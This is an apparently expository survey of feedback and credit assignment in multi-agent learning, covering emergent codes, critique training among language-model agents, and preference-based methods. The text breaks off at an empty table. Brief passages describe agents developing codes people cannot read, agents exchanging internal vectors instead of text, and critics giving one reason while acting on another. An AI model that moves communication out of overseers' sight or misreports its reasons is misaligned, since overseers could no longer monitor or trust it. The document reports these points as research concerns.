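Networked methods need no central program. In the method of Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, each agent has its own private reward, but all want to maximise the group's average. Each agent $i$ keeps its own critic, with parameters $w_i$, and can communicate only with its neighbours. One step of training works as follows:

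1. The agent computes its critic's error, $e_i = r_i - \mu_i + Q(\text{next}; w_i) - Q(\text{now}; w_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is a running average of its own reward.
2. It corrects its critic to get $\tilde w_i = w_i + \beta\, e_i \nabla Q$, where $\beta$ is the step size.
3. It sends $\tilde w_i$ to its neighbours and replaces its own parameters with a weighted average:

$$w_i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\, \tilde w_j$$

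The weight $c_{ij}$ is zero for agents that aren't neighbours. The agent also updates its policy, using a baseline like COMA's that it calculates from its own critic.

Suppose three agents stand in a row and their critics value some joint action at 9, 3 and 0. In each round, every agent averages its value with its neighbours' values, giving each neighbour a weight of one third and itself the rest. The values are 7, 4 and 1 after one round, and 6, 4 and 2 after two. They approach 4, the average of the original values, although the agents at the two ends never communicate directly with each other. In practice, the agents average their critics' parameters rather than the values, and the critics keep learning between rounds.

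These exchanges count as feedback because each critic estimates the value of joint actions, including the neighbour's. An agent whose action harms its neighbours receives critics that give the action a low value, and then updates its policy to choose that action less often. Zhang and colleagues proved that the method converges when the critics are linear functions, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

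Each agent reveals its critic's parameters but not its reward function or policy, and it must see the full state and every agent's actions. The privacy is limited, because a neighbour that knew an agent's parameters before and after a correction could work out the error that caused it, and that error depends on the private reward.

Averaging can also disrupt learning. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler, 2025), a student project, tested it on agents that see only part of the state and have to spread out over a set of landmarks. Training ten agents with averaged critics was unstable. A gentler version, which only penalises an agent's critic for differing from its neighbours' critics, was stable. Neither method did better than training without exchanging critics. But all the agents received the same reward, so they had less to learn from one another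 than agents with private rewards would.

The networked agents in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (2023) reveal much more. Each agent broadcasts its whole policy and a score for it, and its neighbours use the scores to decide which policy to adopt.

People can't read or write a critic's parameters, so they can't take part in averaging them, though another networked method uses human comparisons in place of exchanged values. Short messages look like a better channel for agents and people to share.

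### Why learned codes are hard to read

Training rewards a code for helping the team, whether or not people can understand it. If two agents swapped the meanings of all their symbols in the same way, they would score the same. The meanings also depend on the details of the task. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), agents had to identify objects in images. Their messages encoded each object's position, but when the agents saw the scene from different viewpoints, their messages mainly encoded colour.

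The symbols that agents exchange may not refer to objects, even when they seem to. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes an experiment in which two agents learned to tell pictures apart by exchanging symbols. The agents still succeeded when researchers replaced the pictures with random noise, so they were probably using the symbols to compare shallow visual properties rather than to name what the pictures showed.

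Researchers can sometimes decode a simple code after agents have learned it. Foerster and colleagues sampled 1,000 episodes of the three-prisoner riddle and found that the light indicated whether one or two prisoners had already visited the room. Larger codes are harder to decode. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), a classifier guessed an agent's situation from its symbols with 58% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) presents a program that extracts rules from such codes and notes that few researchers have studied how to interpret them.

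The problem also affects language models, whose messages start out readable. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys systems in which language-model agents pass each other internal vectors instead of text.

### Agents that describe what they see in words

An alternative is to teach agents a human language from the start. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that uses fixed rules to describe any observation. For agents hunting prey on a grid, it uses six words ("Prey", "North", "South", "East", "West" and "Center") and might output "Prey North". While the agents learn the task by reinforcement, they also learn to produce these descriptions from their observations, and to represent each description in a similar way to the observation it describes. They then use the language to communicate.

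Toquebiau and colleagues compared these agents with three kinds that invented their own codes, including one that learned to keep its code close to a numerical representation of the same descriptions. The language agents finished best in all five tasks, with seven runs each, and learned fastest in three. Their messages averaged 1.19 words. The margin was smallest in a task where two agents had to find landmarks of the same colour. The language agents started slowly in that task, and agents with an ordinary learned code nearly matched them by the end.

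Part of the gain came from learning the language itself. Agents that learned it but never sent a message outperformed agents that neither learned it nor communicated, so learning to describe a scene seems to help an agent represent it. The researchers had also designed each vocabulary to cover what mattered for the task, a hint that agents with ordinary learned codes didn't get. This may explain why the result differs from *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, where agents with a preset, fully readable code were less efficient than agents that invented their own.

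A common language should also help agents work with others they didn't train with. Toquebiau and colleagues formed teams of four from agents that had trained in separate groups. The language agents' success rate fell moderately as the teams became more mixed, but it stayed the highest in every combination. The success rate fell more for agents with learned codes, even those whose codes stayed close to the descriptions.

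The test of interaction with people was much weaker because no people took part. The researchers inserted messages such as "Prey North" themselves and measured how the agents' choices changed. Agents generally became more likely to move in the named direction, although the effect of "Prey West" was less clear because they already tended to go left. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) aims to allow freer conversation by using synthetic messages to train agents to understand natural language from human teammates.

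By the test above, "Prey North" is an observation, whether a person or an agent sends it. The six-word vocabulary has no words for telling an agent that it did something wrong. A channel that people and agents can both use for feedback needs words for judging behaviour as well as describing scenes.

### Corrections in a simulated rescue

In *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (Ravanbakhsh and Moradi, 2026), an operator uses ordinary language to redirect a team of two drones and two ground robots as they search a simulated disaster area for victims. The operator might tell the team to prioritize victims near a collapsed factory and avoid a chemical spill. A language model turns the instruction into a structured list of priorities and hazards, which goes into a shared workspace where the robots also post what they find. A high-level policy then chooses a strategy for the team, and each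 robot carries out its part using its own policy.

The team adjusted its strategy after about 70–72% of the corrections tested, usually within one or two decisions. A similar team without the language component did so after about 50%. That team couldn't interpret the corrections, so it would presumably have made many of its adjustments anyway, and the same may be true of some of the full system's adjustments. The paper's summary table describes adaptation to human input as "Immediate", which fits the speed of the successful cases but leaves out the nearly three in ten corrections that the team didn't follow.

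Ravanbakhsh and Moradi describe human operators giving instructions, but they don't mention recruiting any participants, and the whole experiment took place in a two-dimensional simulation. The results therefore don't show how well the system would handle vague or mistaken instructions from people under stress. They do suggest that human language and exchange between agents can support each other, since performance fell to about 62% of the full system's without the language component and to about 55% without the shared workspace.

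### Whether a readable message is a faithful one

Readable messages can lead people to believe that agents understand the words when they don't. For example, a hunting agent might send "Prey North" to a partner that has learned to leave its area after any message. If north is the only way out, the partner will move north, and an observer would conclude that it understood the words. But if the observer then sends "Prey East", the partner may not go east. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) examines agents that learn to coordinate without being understood.

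The language agents learn to produce words only by matching the rule-based descriptions, so speakers aren't rewarded for turning "north" into a private signal for something else. The listener's policy, however, learns from reward and can use the words in any way that raises the score. A message can also be accurate but incomplete, since the descriptions mention only what the designers included. Written critiques between language models can also be misleading, because a model may give one reason for a change and act on another.

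A high score doesn't show whether agents use the messages they receive, since agents that learned the language did better even when they sent nothing. Changing a message and watching how the listener responds is a better test. Toquebiau and colleagues ran a small version of it by inserting messages, but they did so in an empty grid, so the result doesn't show what an agent would do if a person's message contradicted what the agent could see.

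## Written critique among language-model agents

A language model can write a critique explaining what is wrong with another model's answer. If the critique is used only as text, it affects only the receiver's next attempt. A training program can also convert the critique, or the result it led to, into a number and use it to adjust the agents' weights. Many systems combine the two methods by having agents exchange critiques as text and training them with rewards for exchanges that end well.

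In the experiments below, "ending well" almost always means matching a known answer or passing a program's tests. People supplied many of the problems and answer keys, but nobody read or rated the agents' critiques during training.

### One cycle of answer, critique and revision

Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *MALT*, trained three copies of Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, to work in sequence:

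1. The generator sees the question and writes a solution.
2. The verifier sees the question and the solution, and writes a critique. It does not see the correct answer.
3. The refiner sees the question, the solution and the critique, and writes the final answer.

Only the final answer gets a score, which is 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. To find out how much a critique contributed, the training program samples three solutions to each question, three critiques of each solution and three revisions after each critique, which makes 27 final answers. The value of a critique is the share of its revisions that are correct, and the value of a solution is the average value of its critiques.

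Suppose the generator makes an arithmetic error. The first critique identifies the error, and two of the three revisions based on it are correct, so its value is 0.67. The second critique is vague and leads to one correct revision, so its value is 0.33. The third approves the solution and leads to no correct revisions, so its value is 0. The solution's value is the average of the three, 0.33. Values above 0.5 count as good, so only the first critique is good.

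All three agents first learn to imitate the good examples for their role. The verifier and refiner then train on pairs by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy from comparisons without a reward model. Here the verifier would learn to prefer the first critique to the other two. MALT uses the answer key to choose the preferred output in every pair, but a person could make the same comparisons or compare two whole runs of the team.

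This procedure rewards critiques for helping the refiner, whether or not they are accurate, so a critique that blames the wrong step but prompts a correct revision counts as good. The values also reflect how the refiner responds before training, because the program collects all 27 answers before training starts.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on competition maths (MATH), common-sense questions (CSQA) and school maths (GSM8K). With voting, the system runs three times and returns the most common answer.

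| System | MATH | CSQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 49.50 | 74.50 | 84.25 |
| Untrained team | 51.75 | 77.50 | 84.75 |
| Trained team | 52.25 | 77.50 | 83.50 |
| Untrained team, with voting | 53.50 | 79.00 | 87.00 |
| Trained team, with voting | 57.25 | 81.50 | 90.50 |

Motwani and colleagues calculate their headline relative gains of between 7% and 16% by comparing the last row with the first. Much of that difference comes from voting and from using a team, whether or not it is trained. When teams vote, training adds 2.5 to 3.75 percentage points over an untrained team. Without voting, training adds almost nothing. They attribute this to occasional hallucinations by the trained models, which voting filters out.

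The critique itself seems to matter. In tests with voting, a trained generator alone scored 84.75% on GSM8K and 78.75% on CSQA. Adding a refiner that received no critique left the GSM8K score unchanged and lowered the CSQA score to 76.25%. The last row gives the results with the verifier added as well.

### Training a whole discussion

Agents can also criticise one another without a dedicated critic, since a teammate's reasoning serves as criticism when it contradicts an agent's own. In *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025), agents answered a question independently, then read everyone's answers and wrote new ones. After three turns, the majority answer counted as the team's.

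A separate network, trained on problems with known answers, scores each answer by the estimated probability that it is correct. Each agent's reward combines its own score with the scores of the answers that follow. If $v_{t,a}$ is the score of agent $a$'s answer at turn $t$, and $\bar v_{t'}$ is the average score of all the agents' answers at a later turn $t'$, the reward is

$$R_{t,a} = \frac{v_{t,a} + \sum_{t'>t} \gamma^{t'-t}\,\bar v_{t'}}{\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{t'-t}}.$$

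With one turn left and $\gamma = 1$, an answer that scores 0.2 earns 0.5 if the next answers average 0.8, while an answer that scores 0.6 earns 0.4 if the next answers average 0.2. Agents can therefore be rewarded for a wrong answer that contains a useful idea. They also share credit for improvements they didn't cause, because the later scores average over all agents.

Park and colleagues trained small models on one kind of task and tested teams of three on another. After training on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the team's score on GSM8K rose from 67.7% at the first turn to 72.0% at the third. An untrained team started at the same level, rose slightly, then fell to 64.0%. With the tasks swapped, the trained team gained 2.5 points over the discussion and the untrained team lost 1.4.

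The trained models did no better than the original model when they answered alone, so they had learned to use a discussion rather than to solve the problems on their own. Imitation didn't teach this skill. A model trained to copy the best discussions of untrained agents scored 52.5% at the third turn, well below the untrained team.

Training one agent at a time may not teach it to collaborate. In a simplified game, Park and colleagues found that an agent trained with a fixed partner tended to avoid collaborating, even when the partner collaborated at least half the time. Two agents that learned together collaborated much more. Bonuses for good discussion had modest effects. A bonus for accepting a correct majority view made agents better at doing so, but a bonus for persuading others with correct answers did not help.

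### Credit for each speaker

MALT and MAPoRL both share a final score among several messages, but neither directly estimates how the result would have changed if one agent had said something else. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) defines a message's credit as the expected result with that message minus the expected result with a replacement in the same situation. COMA's baseline makes a similar comparison for actions.

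Few methods estimate the effect of replacing a message. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 works up to May 2026 and found only one that did so explicitly. That method, C3, replays the rest of the conversation after each replacement and scores the new result. This takes a lot of computation if every score requires running tests or consulting another model.

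Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid the extra scoring for teams that speak in a fixed order:

1. The program sorts each agent's messages into categories. For multiple-choice questions, the category is the chosen option. For free text, the program groups messages with similar meanings.
2. It runs the team on a batch of attempts and fits a regression that gives each category a worth $\hat\varphi$. The worths of the agents' messages should add up to roughly the team's reward.
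3. It samples what later agents would say after the actual message and after alternatives, and uses the regression to predict the rewards.

Agent $k$'s credit for message $a_k$ is then

$$A_k = \hat\varphi_k(a_k) - \mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_k] + \sum_{j>k}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j \mid a_k] - \mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j]\big),$$

where every average takes the earlier messages as given. The first two terms measure the message's direct effect, and the sum measures its effect through the agents that speak later.

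Suppose a planner chooses equally often between a clear plan worth 0.4 and a confused one worth 0.1. A programmer then writes good code, worth 0.5, or bad code, worth 0.1. The code is good 80% of the time after a clear plan and 30% of the time after a confused one. The programmer's average contribution is 0.42 after a clear plan, 0.22 after a confused plan and 0.32 overall. The planner gets a direct credit of 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 for a clear plan and an indirect credit of 0.42 − 0.32 = 0.10, for a total of 0.25.

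If the programmer then writes bad code, its credit is 0.1 − 0.42 = −0.32. The team's reward is 0.5, slightly below its average of 0.57, so a method that gives both agents the same signal would give each −0.07 and discourage the clear plan. COSAC's two credits also add up to −0.07, but the credit for the clear plan is 0.25, so only the bad code is discouraged.

Adding up separate values works poorly for critique, because the value of a criticism depends on what it criticises. For example, "Check for empty input" helps only if the code doesn't already do so. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore included pairs of categories in the regression. In a two-agent game where only the combination of actions mattered, this reduced the average shortfall in reward from 0.144 to 0.084. The shortfall with shared credit was 0.104.

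In the first language-model test of COSAC, four small agents answered ten science questions in turn, and each could read the earlier agents' reasoning. When the reward required the team to agree on the correct answer, the shortfall from a perfect reward, averaged over training, was 17% lower with COSAC than with the best alternative. In the second test, a planner, a programmer, a reviewer and a finaliser worked on ten coding tasks and were rewarded only for the tests the final program passed. The average shortfall was 61% lower with COSAC than with shared credit.

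The second result is weaker than it appears. One task accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward, and without it the shortfall was only 24% lower. The overall difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051), and the two methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 runs. COSAC seems to speed up learning more than it improves the final program. Its advantage may be larger in bigger teams, since in simulated games shared credit did slightly better with two agents and COSAC did clearly better with ten.

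### Rewards for telling teammates what they need to know

COSAC derives rewards from the team's result. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a message for what it adds to the listeners' knowledge.

Their agents have to choose the best of four options, each rated −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes. The option with the highest total is the best, but each agent sees only some of the ratings. From what agent $i$ knows, written $K_i$, a program calculates the probability that each option is best by considering every complete table that fits. The team's surprisal adds up how unlikely the correct option $y^*$ looks to each agent:

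$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

A statement earns a reward for reducing $\Phi$. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it earns one bit for each, or two in total. Repeating a rating that everyone already knows earns nothing. To discourage fabrication, a statement earns this reward only if it is true and the speaker had evidence for it. A lucky guess earns no such reward, and a fabricated statement incurs a penalty.

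A request for information does not immediately change what anyone knows, so the program scores it by how much a truthful reply would reduce $\Phi$, whether or not anyone replies. Agents also earn rewards for private answers that make good use of what they have heard.

Chen and colleagues trained three models this way and tested them on seven other collaboration tasks. The table gives their average score out of 100. The middle column gives the scores of models that trained in the same environment but received feedback only on the team's final result.

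| Model | Before training | Result-only training | Information rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

The agents' behaviour changed too. In one task, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%. In mathematical discussions, the share of messages in which they tried to correct an error rose from 2.5% to 11.1%, though Chen and colleagues did not check whether the corrections were right. Across the three models, agents ignored their teammates' input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%, but withheld information about as often as before.

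Many of these statements are observations rather than feedback under the earlier test, because they don't depend on what the other agent did. But their reward depends on what the listeners don't yet know, as does the value of a good criticism. The method works because the program has access to the whole table. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need another way to measure a message's value.

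### Roles or feedback?

Teams of language models often have a planner, a solver and a reviewer. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) tested the effects of these roles and of feedback separately, without training any weights. One model played all three agents, which worked on a problem for up to six cycles. When the third agent approved an answer, the team submitted it to an evaluator that had the correct answer. If the submitted answer was wrong, the evaluator returned a verdict and a hint, which the agents could use in the next cycle.

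The first kind of team had instructions for a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer. In the second, all three agents had the same general prompt. The third was like the second but did not receive the evaluator's feedback. The table shows results for gemma-4 on 1,600 competition maths problems.

| Team | First answer correct | Wrong first answers later corrected | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
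| Roles, with feedback | 80.2% | 22.2% | 84.6% |
| No roles, with feedback | 80.2% | 60.9% | 92.1% |
| No roles, feedback withheld | 80.2% | 5.1% | 81.3% |

Among teams without roles, feedback added about 11 percentage points to final accuracy. Among teams with access to feedback, roles lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. Teams without roles also corrected more of their mistakes in tests with two other models and on a set of college science problems. The team in the third row lacked both roles and feedback, so comparing only the first and third rows would have made roles look useful.

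The Reviewer often refused to approve an answer, so the team missed its chance to get feedback. On problems it first got wrong, the gemma-4 team with roles submitted 1.27 answers on average, compared with 3.20 for the team without roles. The team with roles submitted nothing in 84 of its 316 cases. When the researchers kept the role instructions but submitted the team's answer in every cycle, the share of mistakes corrected rose from 19.8% to 61.3% on a set of 400 problems. The team without roles corrected 54.9% on the same set, which was not significantly different from 61.3%.

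Roles may still help agents use each piece of feedback. When the researchers compared teams after equal numbers of verdicts, the difference was close to zero. After they corrected for a scoring error, teams with roles had a small advantage of 2.9 points.

This evaluator could see the correct answer when it wrote its hints, so it is a much better critic than a teammate could be. At most 2.3% of its negative verdicts contained the answer word for word, and excluding those cases barely changed the gemma-4 result. The researchers did not check for hints that revealed part of the answer.

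They also compared the teams with a single agent under the same limit on model calls. With gemma-4, the single agent got 86.9% right, more than the team with roles (84.6%) or the team without feedback (81.3%). With gpt-oss, it got 79.0%, less than the team with roles (80.3%) or the team without feedback (81.9%), though only the difference from the team without feedback was significant. The single agents came from an earlier set of runs and used about half as many calls as the teams. They left the team that had feedback but no roles out of the comparison, so it doesn't show whether the best team would beat a single agent with equally good feedback.

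### Agents that share a model can share its mistakes

The main objection to critique among copies of one model is that the critic may have the same blind spots as the author. If both misread a question in the same way, the critic will approve the wrong answer, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

The roles experiment offers some support for this. When gemma-4 agents without roles received no feedback, they kept the same answer throughout 84.5% of the runs that started with a mistake. Discussion alone rarely changed their answer, but this doesn't prove that they shared a blind spot, because they had no outside sign that the answer was wrong. The figure for gpt-oss was 20.8%, so the problem depends heavily on the model.

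Agents that start out disagreeing can also settle on the wrong answer. The untrained teams in Park and colleagues' experiments got worse between the second turn and the third, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that agents abandon correct answers when a majority is wrong. Chen and colleagues' training improved their three models by only 0.6 to 3.3 points on a test of how well models answer under peer influence.

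However, copies of a model don't always make the same mistake. Their answers vary between attempts, which is why voting helped MALT. Teams can also mix models. Park and colleagues report that training two different models together improved their joint performance, but they tested only pairs of agents with two turns of discussion.

An answer key gives further protection during training, because agents earn nothing for agreeing on a wrong answer. This protection weakens when the critic's opinion becomes the reward. In Peng, Zhu and colleagues' *SAGE* (2026), one model plays four agents, which set problems, plan how to solve them, solve them and criticise. Half of the planner's reward is the critic's score for the plan and half is for correct formatting, so the planner earns nothing extra when its plan leads to a correct answer. The critic's own reward, which is optional, depends only on the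 format of its output. Training could therefore lead both agents to favour plans that look good but don't work.

The solver has a safeguard, because 60% of its reward comes from an external check of the answer. Average accuracy across nine maths and coding tests rose from 47.6% to 50.1% for one model and from 55.7% to 55.9% for another. A team that writes essays or policy proposals would have no such check, so its critics would need another standard, such as human judgement.

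## Human comparisons of a whole team's behaviour

The experiments on written critique usually measured a team's success against an answer key or a set of tests. Where no such check exists, a person can watch recordings of two attempts by the team, each showing every agent, and pick the better one, just as Christiano and colleagues' raters compared two clips of one agent. The only other change to the method is that the reward model predicts the rater's choices from the team's total reward.

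The rater gives one label per pair, however many agents there are. This saves effort but brings back the problem of credit assignment.

### One label for several agents

Suppose two robots are clearing boxes out of a storeroom. In one recording, robot 1 carries out five boxes while robot 2 stands in the doorway and gets in its way. In the other, robot 1 carries out two boxes and robot 2 carries out one. A person would probably prefer the first recording because more boxes left the room.

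Suppose the reward model scores each robot separately and adds up the scores. If the first recording's total is higher by 2, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.88. That difference could be +3 for robot 1 and −1 for robot 2, or +1 for each. Both splits predict the label equally well, but the second would reward robot 2 for standing in doorways.

More comparisons help identify each robot's contribution only if the robots' behaviour doesn't always vary together. If robot 1 behaves identically in two recordings and robot 2 doesn't, the label must reflect what robot 2 did. But if robot 1 always works hard when robot 2 blocks the door, no number of comparisons will separate their contributions.

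Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, call this mismatch "global-local preference inconsistency". They expect it, for example, when operators of different skill control the robots being recorded. An agent that learns only from the winning recording may then copy a poor performance and ignore a better one in the losing recording. Their method requires an extra label for each agent, while other methods try to split the single team label.

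### Splitting a team label over time and agents

The multi-agent preference transformer, from Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Global Preferences*, is a reward model that learns which moments and which combinations of agents matter. A transformer is a network that weighs the parts of its input against one another. In Kou and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, the model scores a recording as

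$$\sum_t w_t\, f(\rho_{1,t}, \dots, \rho_{n,t}),$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is a score for what agent $i$ saw and did at step $t$. The function $f$ is a transformer that combines the agents' scores, and $w_t$ is a learned weight for the step. The model can therefore give a decisive moment more weight than the minutes of walking around it.

Zhu and colleagues report that the learned reward closely resembled one written by experts. Kou and colleagues, who proposed a rival method, plotted the model's predictions against the true reward in one task from the battle game StarCraft and found a poor match. Both results can be right, because a model can predict the labels well and still divide the reward wrongly.

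Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, do without a separate reward model. Their method learns from a fixed set of recordings of a team with a common reward:

1. Each agent has a network that estimates the value $q_i$ of its action and another that estimates the value $v_i$ of its situation. A mixing network adds up the agents' values with learned weights, $Q = \sum_i w_i q_i + b$, and combines the $v_i$ into $V$ in a similar way.
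2. These values imply a reward for each step, $r = Q - \gamma V(\text{next})$. The program puts the implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the values until they predict the labels.
3. Each agent learns to copy the actions in the recordings, giving each action a weight of $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours good ones.

If two agents' actions have values of 4 and 2, with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 and $b = 0$, then $Q$ is 5. If the next situation is worth 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the implied reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4.

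In the last step, every agent uses the team's $Q$ and $V$, so for a good joint step all agents copy their own actions equally strongly, even an agent that did badly. Bui and colleagues proved that each agent still ends up favouring the actions with high $w_i q_i$ if the agents in the recordings chose their actions independently. The storeroom robots would break this condition if one always slacked when the other worked.

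Bui and colleagues found no human-labelled comparisons for multi-agent tasks, so they generated comparisons without human labellers. They used a simple rule to rank recordings from better-trained teams higher, and separately had the language model GPT-4o compare recordings using details such as the units' remaining health. The table shows the percentage of battles won, averaged over 19 StarCraft tasks.

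| Method | Rule-based labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the preferred recordings | 25.8 | 29.9 |
| Train a reward model, then the policies | 24.4 | 29.5 |
| Learn values directly, equal weights for agents | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| O-MAPL, learned weights for agents | 35.1 | 38.5 |

Most of the gain over the reward model came from learning values directly, and the learned weights added less than three points. Results varied widely within most tasks. Every method did better with GPT-4o's labels than with the rule's, perhaps because the rule was based only on where a recording came from, not on what happened in it.

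*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses comparisons while the agents are acting. It computes one advantage for the central critic and a separate one for each agent. Its labels also come from a program, which compares total rewards or queries a language model.

### Why recordings of good teamwork are not enough

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies when a fixed set of comparisons is enough to find a Nash equilibrium among agents with separate interests. It shows that the set can include the equilibrium and still not be enough.

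The following two games illustrate why. Each cell gives the rewards of agents 1 and 2.

| What the agents do | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only agent 1 defects | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| Only agent 2 defects | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |

In game A, cooperating always earns an agent more, so the only equilibrium is mutual cooperation. Game B is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is mutual defection. Suppose the recordings show only the first two rows. Both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection in either game, so the labels are the same. The data contain the equilibrium of each game, but no algorithm can determine from them which game the agents are playing.

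Recordings in which one agent defects alone would distinguish game A from game B, because agent 1 prefers mutual cooperation to defecting alone in game A and has the opposite preference in game B. The data must therefore have unilateral coverage, meaning that they include an equilibrium and the ways any single agent could deviate from it.

The theory also assumes a separate label for each agent. A rater who picks the recording with the higher total would prefer mutual cooperation to a lone defection in both games (6 against 4 in the first, 6 against 5 in the second), so a team label wouldn't reveal agent 1's temptation to defect. This limitation disappears when all the agents have the same reward, because no agent can then gain at the team's expense.

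Unilateral coverage requires far less data than full coverage. With ten agents and five actions each, there are only 40 ways for one agent to depart from a given joint action, a tiny fraction of all the joint actions. But nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, so people would have to compare a wide variety of behaviour, including some that looks clearly bad.

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds two practical remedies for weak data, one of which is to smooth the predicted rewards over time. A recording with a total reward of 6 over three steps could get rewards of 6, 0 and 0 or of 2, 2 and 2, and the Bradley–Terry formula treats these as equal. A penalty on the squared differences between consecutive rewards pushes the model towards the even version, which gives the agents a steadier signal to learn from. The drawback is that some tasks depend on a single moment, such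 as a goal in football.

The other remedy lowers the reward for behaviour that is rare in the data. A reward model may give an unfamiliar action a high score because no comparison has corrected it, and the penalty discourages agents from exploiting these errors. In experiments with simulated preferences, the smoothing improved reward learning and the penalty made training more stable and effective. The results also supported the need for unilateral coverage. But neither remedy can supply the missing information about games A and B.

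### When some of the labels are corrupted

Raters can also be careless or malicious. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, consider an attacker who can inspect all the data and change a fraction $\epsilon$ of it in any way, including the recordings as well as the labels. They assume the uncorrupted labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one label per agent, and that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features.

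Their basic algorithm estimates each agent's reward with a form of logistic regression designed to withstand corrupted samples. It finds a range of rewards that fit the data and calculates optimistic and pessimistic values for each joint policy. It then picks the joint policy with the smallest estimated Nash gap, which is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own policy. In game B, mutual cooperation has a gap of 2 + 2 = 4 and mutual defection has a gap of 0.

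The guarantee depends on what the data cover. For $n$ agents and $m$ comparisons, leaving out constants and terms that shrink with more computation, the gap is at most about

$$n\,\epsilon + \frac{n}{\sqrt m} \quad\text{or}\quad n\sqrt{\epsilon} + \frac{n}{\sqrt m}.$$

The bound on the left holds, very nearly, when the data cover every direction of the feature space, while the bound on the right needs only unilateral coverage. If the corrupted share falls from 4% to 1%, the corruption term falls to a quarter of its size on the left but only to half on the right. Collecting more comparisons shrinks the other term but doesn't reduce the corruption term if the corrupted share stays the same.

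Both algorithms would take too long to run on all but small games, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster one with the same $\sqrt\epsilon$ guarantee. It finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of solution in which the agents follow a shared random plan and none can gain by deciding beforehand to ignore it.

These results protect against a corrupted minority of the data, but not against a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for the robot that looks busiest, because the algorithm has no unbiased labels for comparison.

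### Comparisons for teams of language models

*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied team comparisons to pairs of language models. In each round of training, the agents and a comparator, such as an earlier copy of the agents or another model, attempt the same tasks. An annotator picks the better attempt in each pair. In the main experiments, each round produced 20 pairs of attempts, and training used the four whose winning attempts scored highest. Training also reused pairs from earlier rounds, with less weight.

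Liu and colleagues compared two ways of learning from these pairs:

- **Training through a reward model.** The agents make four attempts at a task, and a reward model trained on the pairs scores each one. If the scores are 3, 1, 1 and 3, the average is 2, so training makes the first and last attempts more likely and the others less likely.
- **Direct optimisation.** This is direct preference optimisation applied to a team. For two agents, the program treats the probability that the annotator prefers the winning attempt as

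$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)}},$$

where $\Delta_i$ measures how far training has moved agent $i$ towards its part of the winning attempt and away from its part of the losing one, and $\eta$ is a constant. The program then adjusts the agents to raise $P$.

Neither method divides the credit between the agents. With a reward model, both agents get the same advantage, and with direct optimisation, both get corrections scaled by the same factor, $1 - P$. If a winning travel plan combines a good route with poor restaurants, training reinforces the choice of restaurants as well as the route.

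The agents worked on four tasks:

- **Summaries:** one agent writes a short summary of a Reddit post and the other a detailed one.
- **Code:** one agent writes a helper function and the other writes a main function that should use it.
- **Function calls:** the agents divide up the calls to software tools that a request requires.
- **Trips:** one agent plans the route, transport and accommodation, and the other plans restaurants and attractions.

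In the first of three arrangements, both the agents and the comparator worked as separate models that couldn't see each other's work. In the second, both were central models with access to all the information, and each produced the whole team's answer. In the third, separate agents learned from comparisons with a central comparator. A central model was about as large as two separate agents together.

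The table shows quality scores for the summaries and percentages of correct or acceptable answers for the other tasks. The "True reward" results come from separate agents trained directly on the score that the annotator's choices were based on, using the same kind of policy update as the reward-model method.

| Agents / comparator | Method | Summaries | Code | Function calls | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
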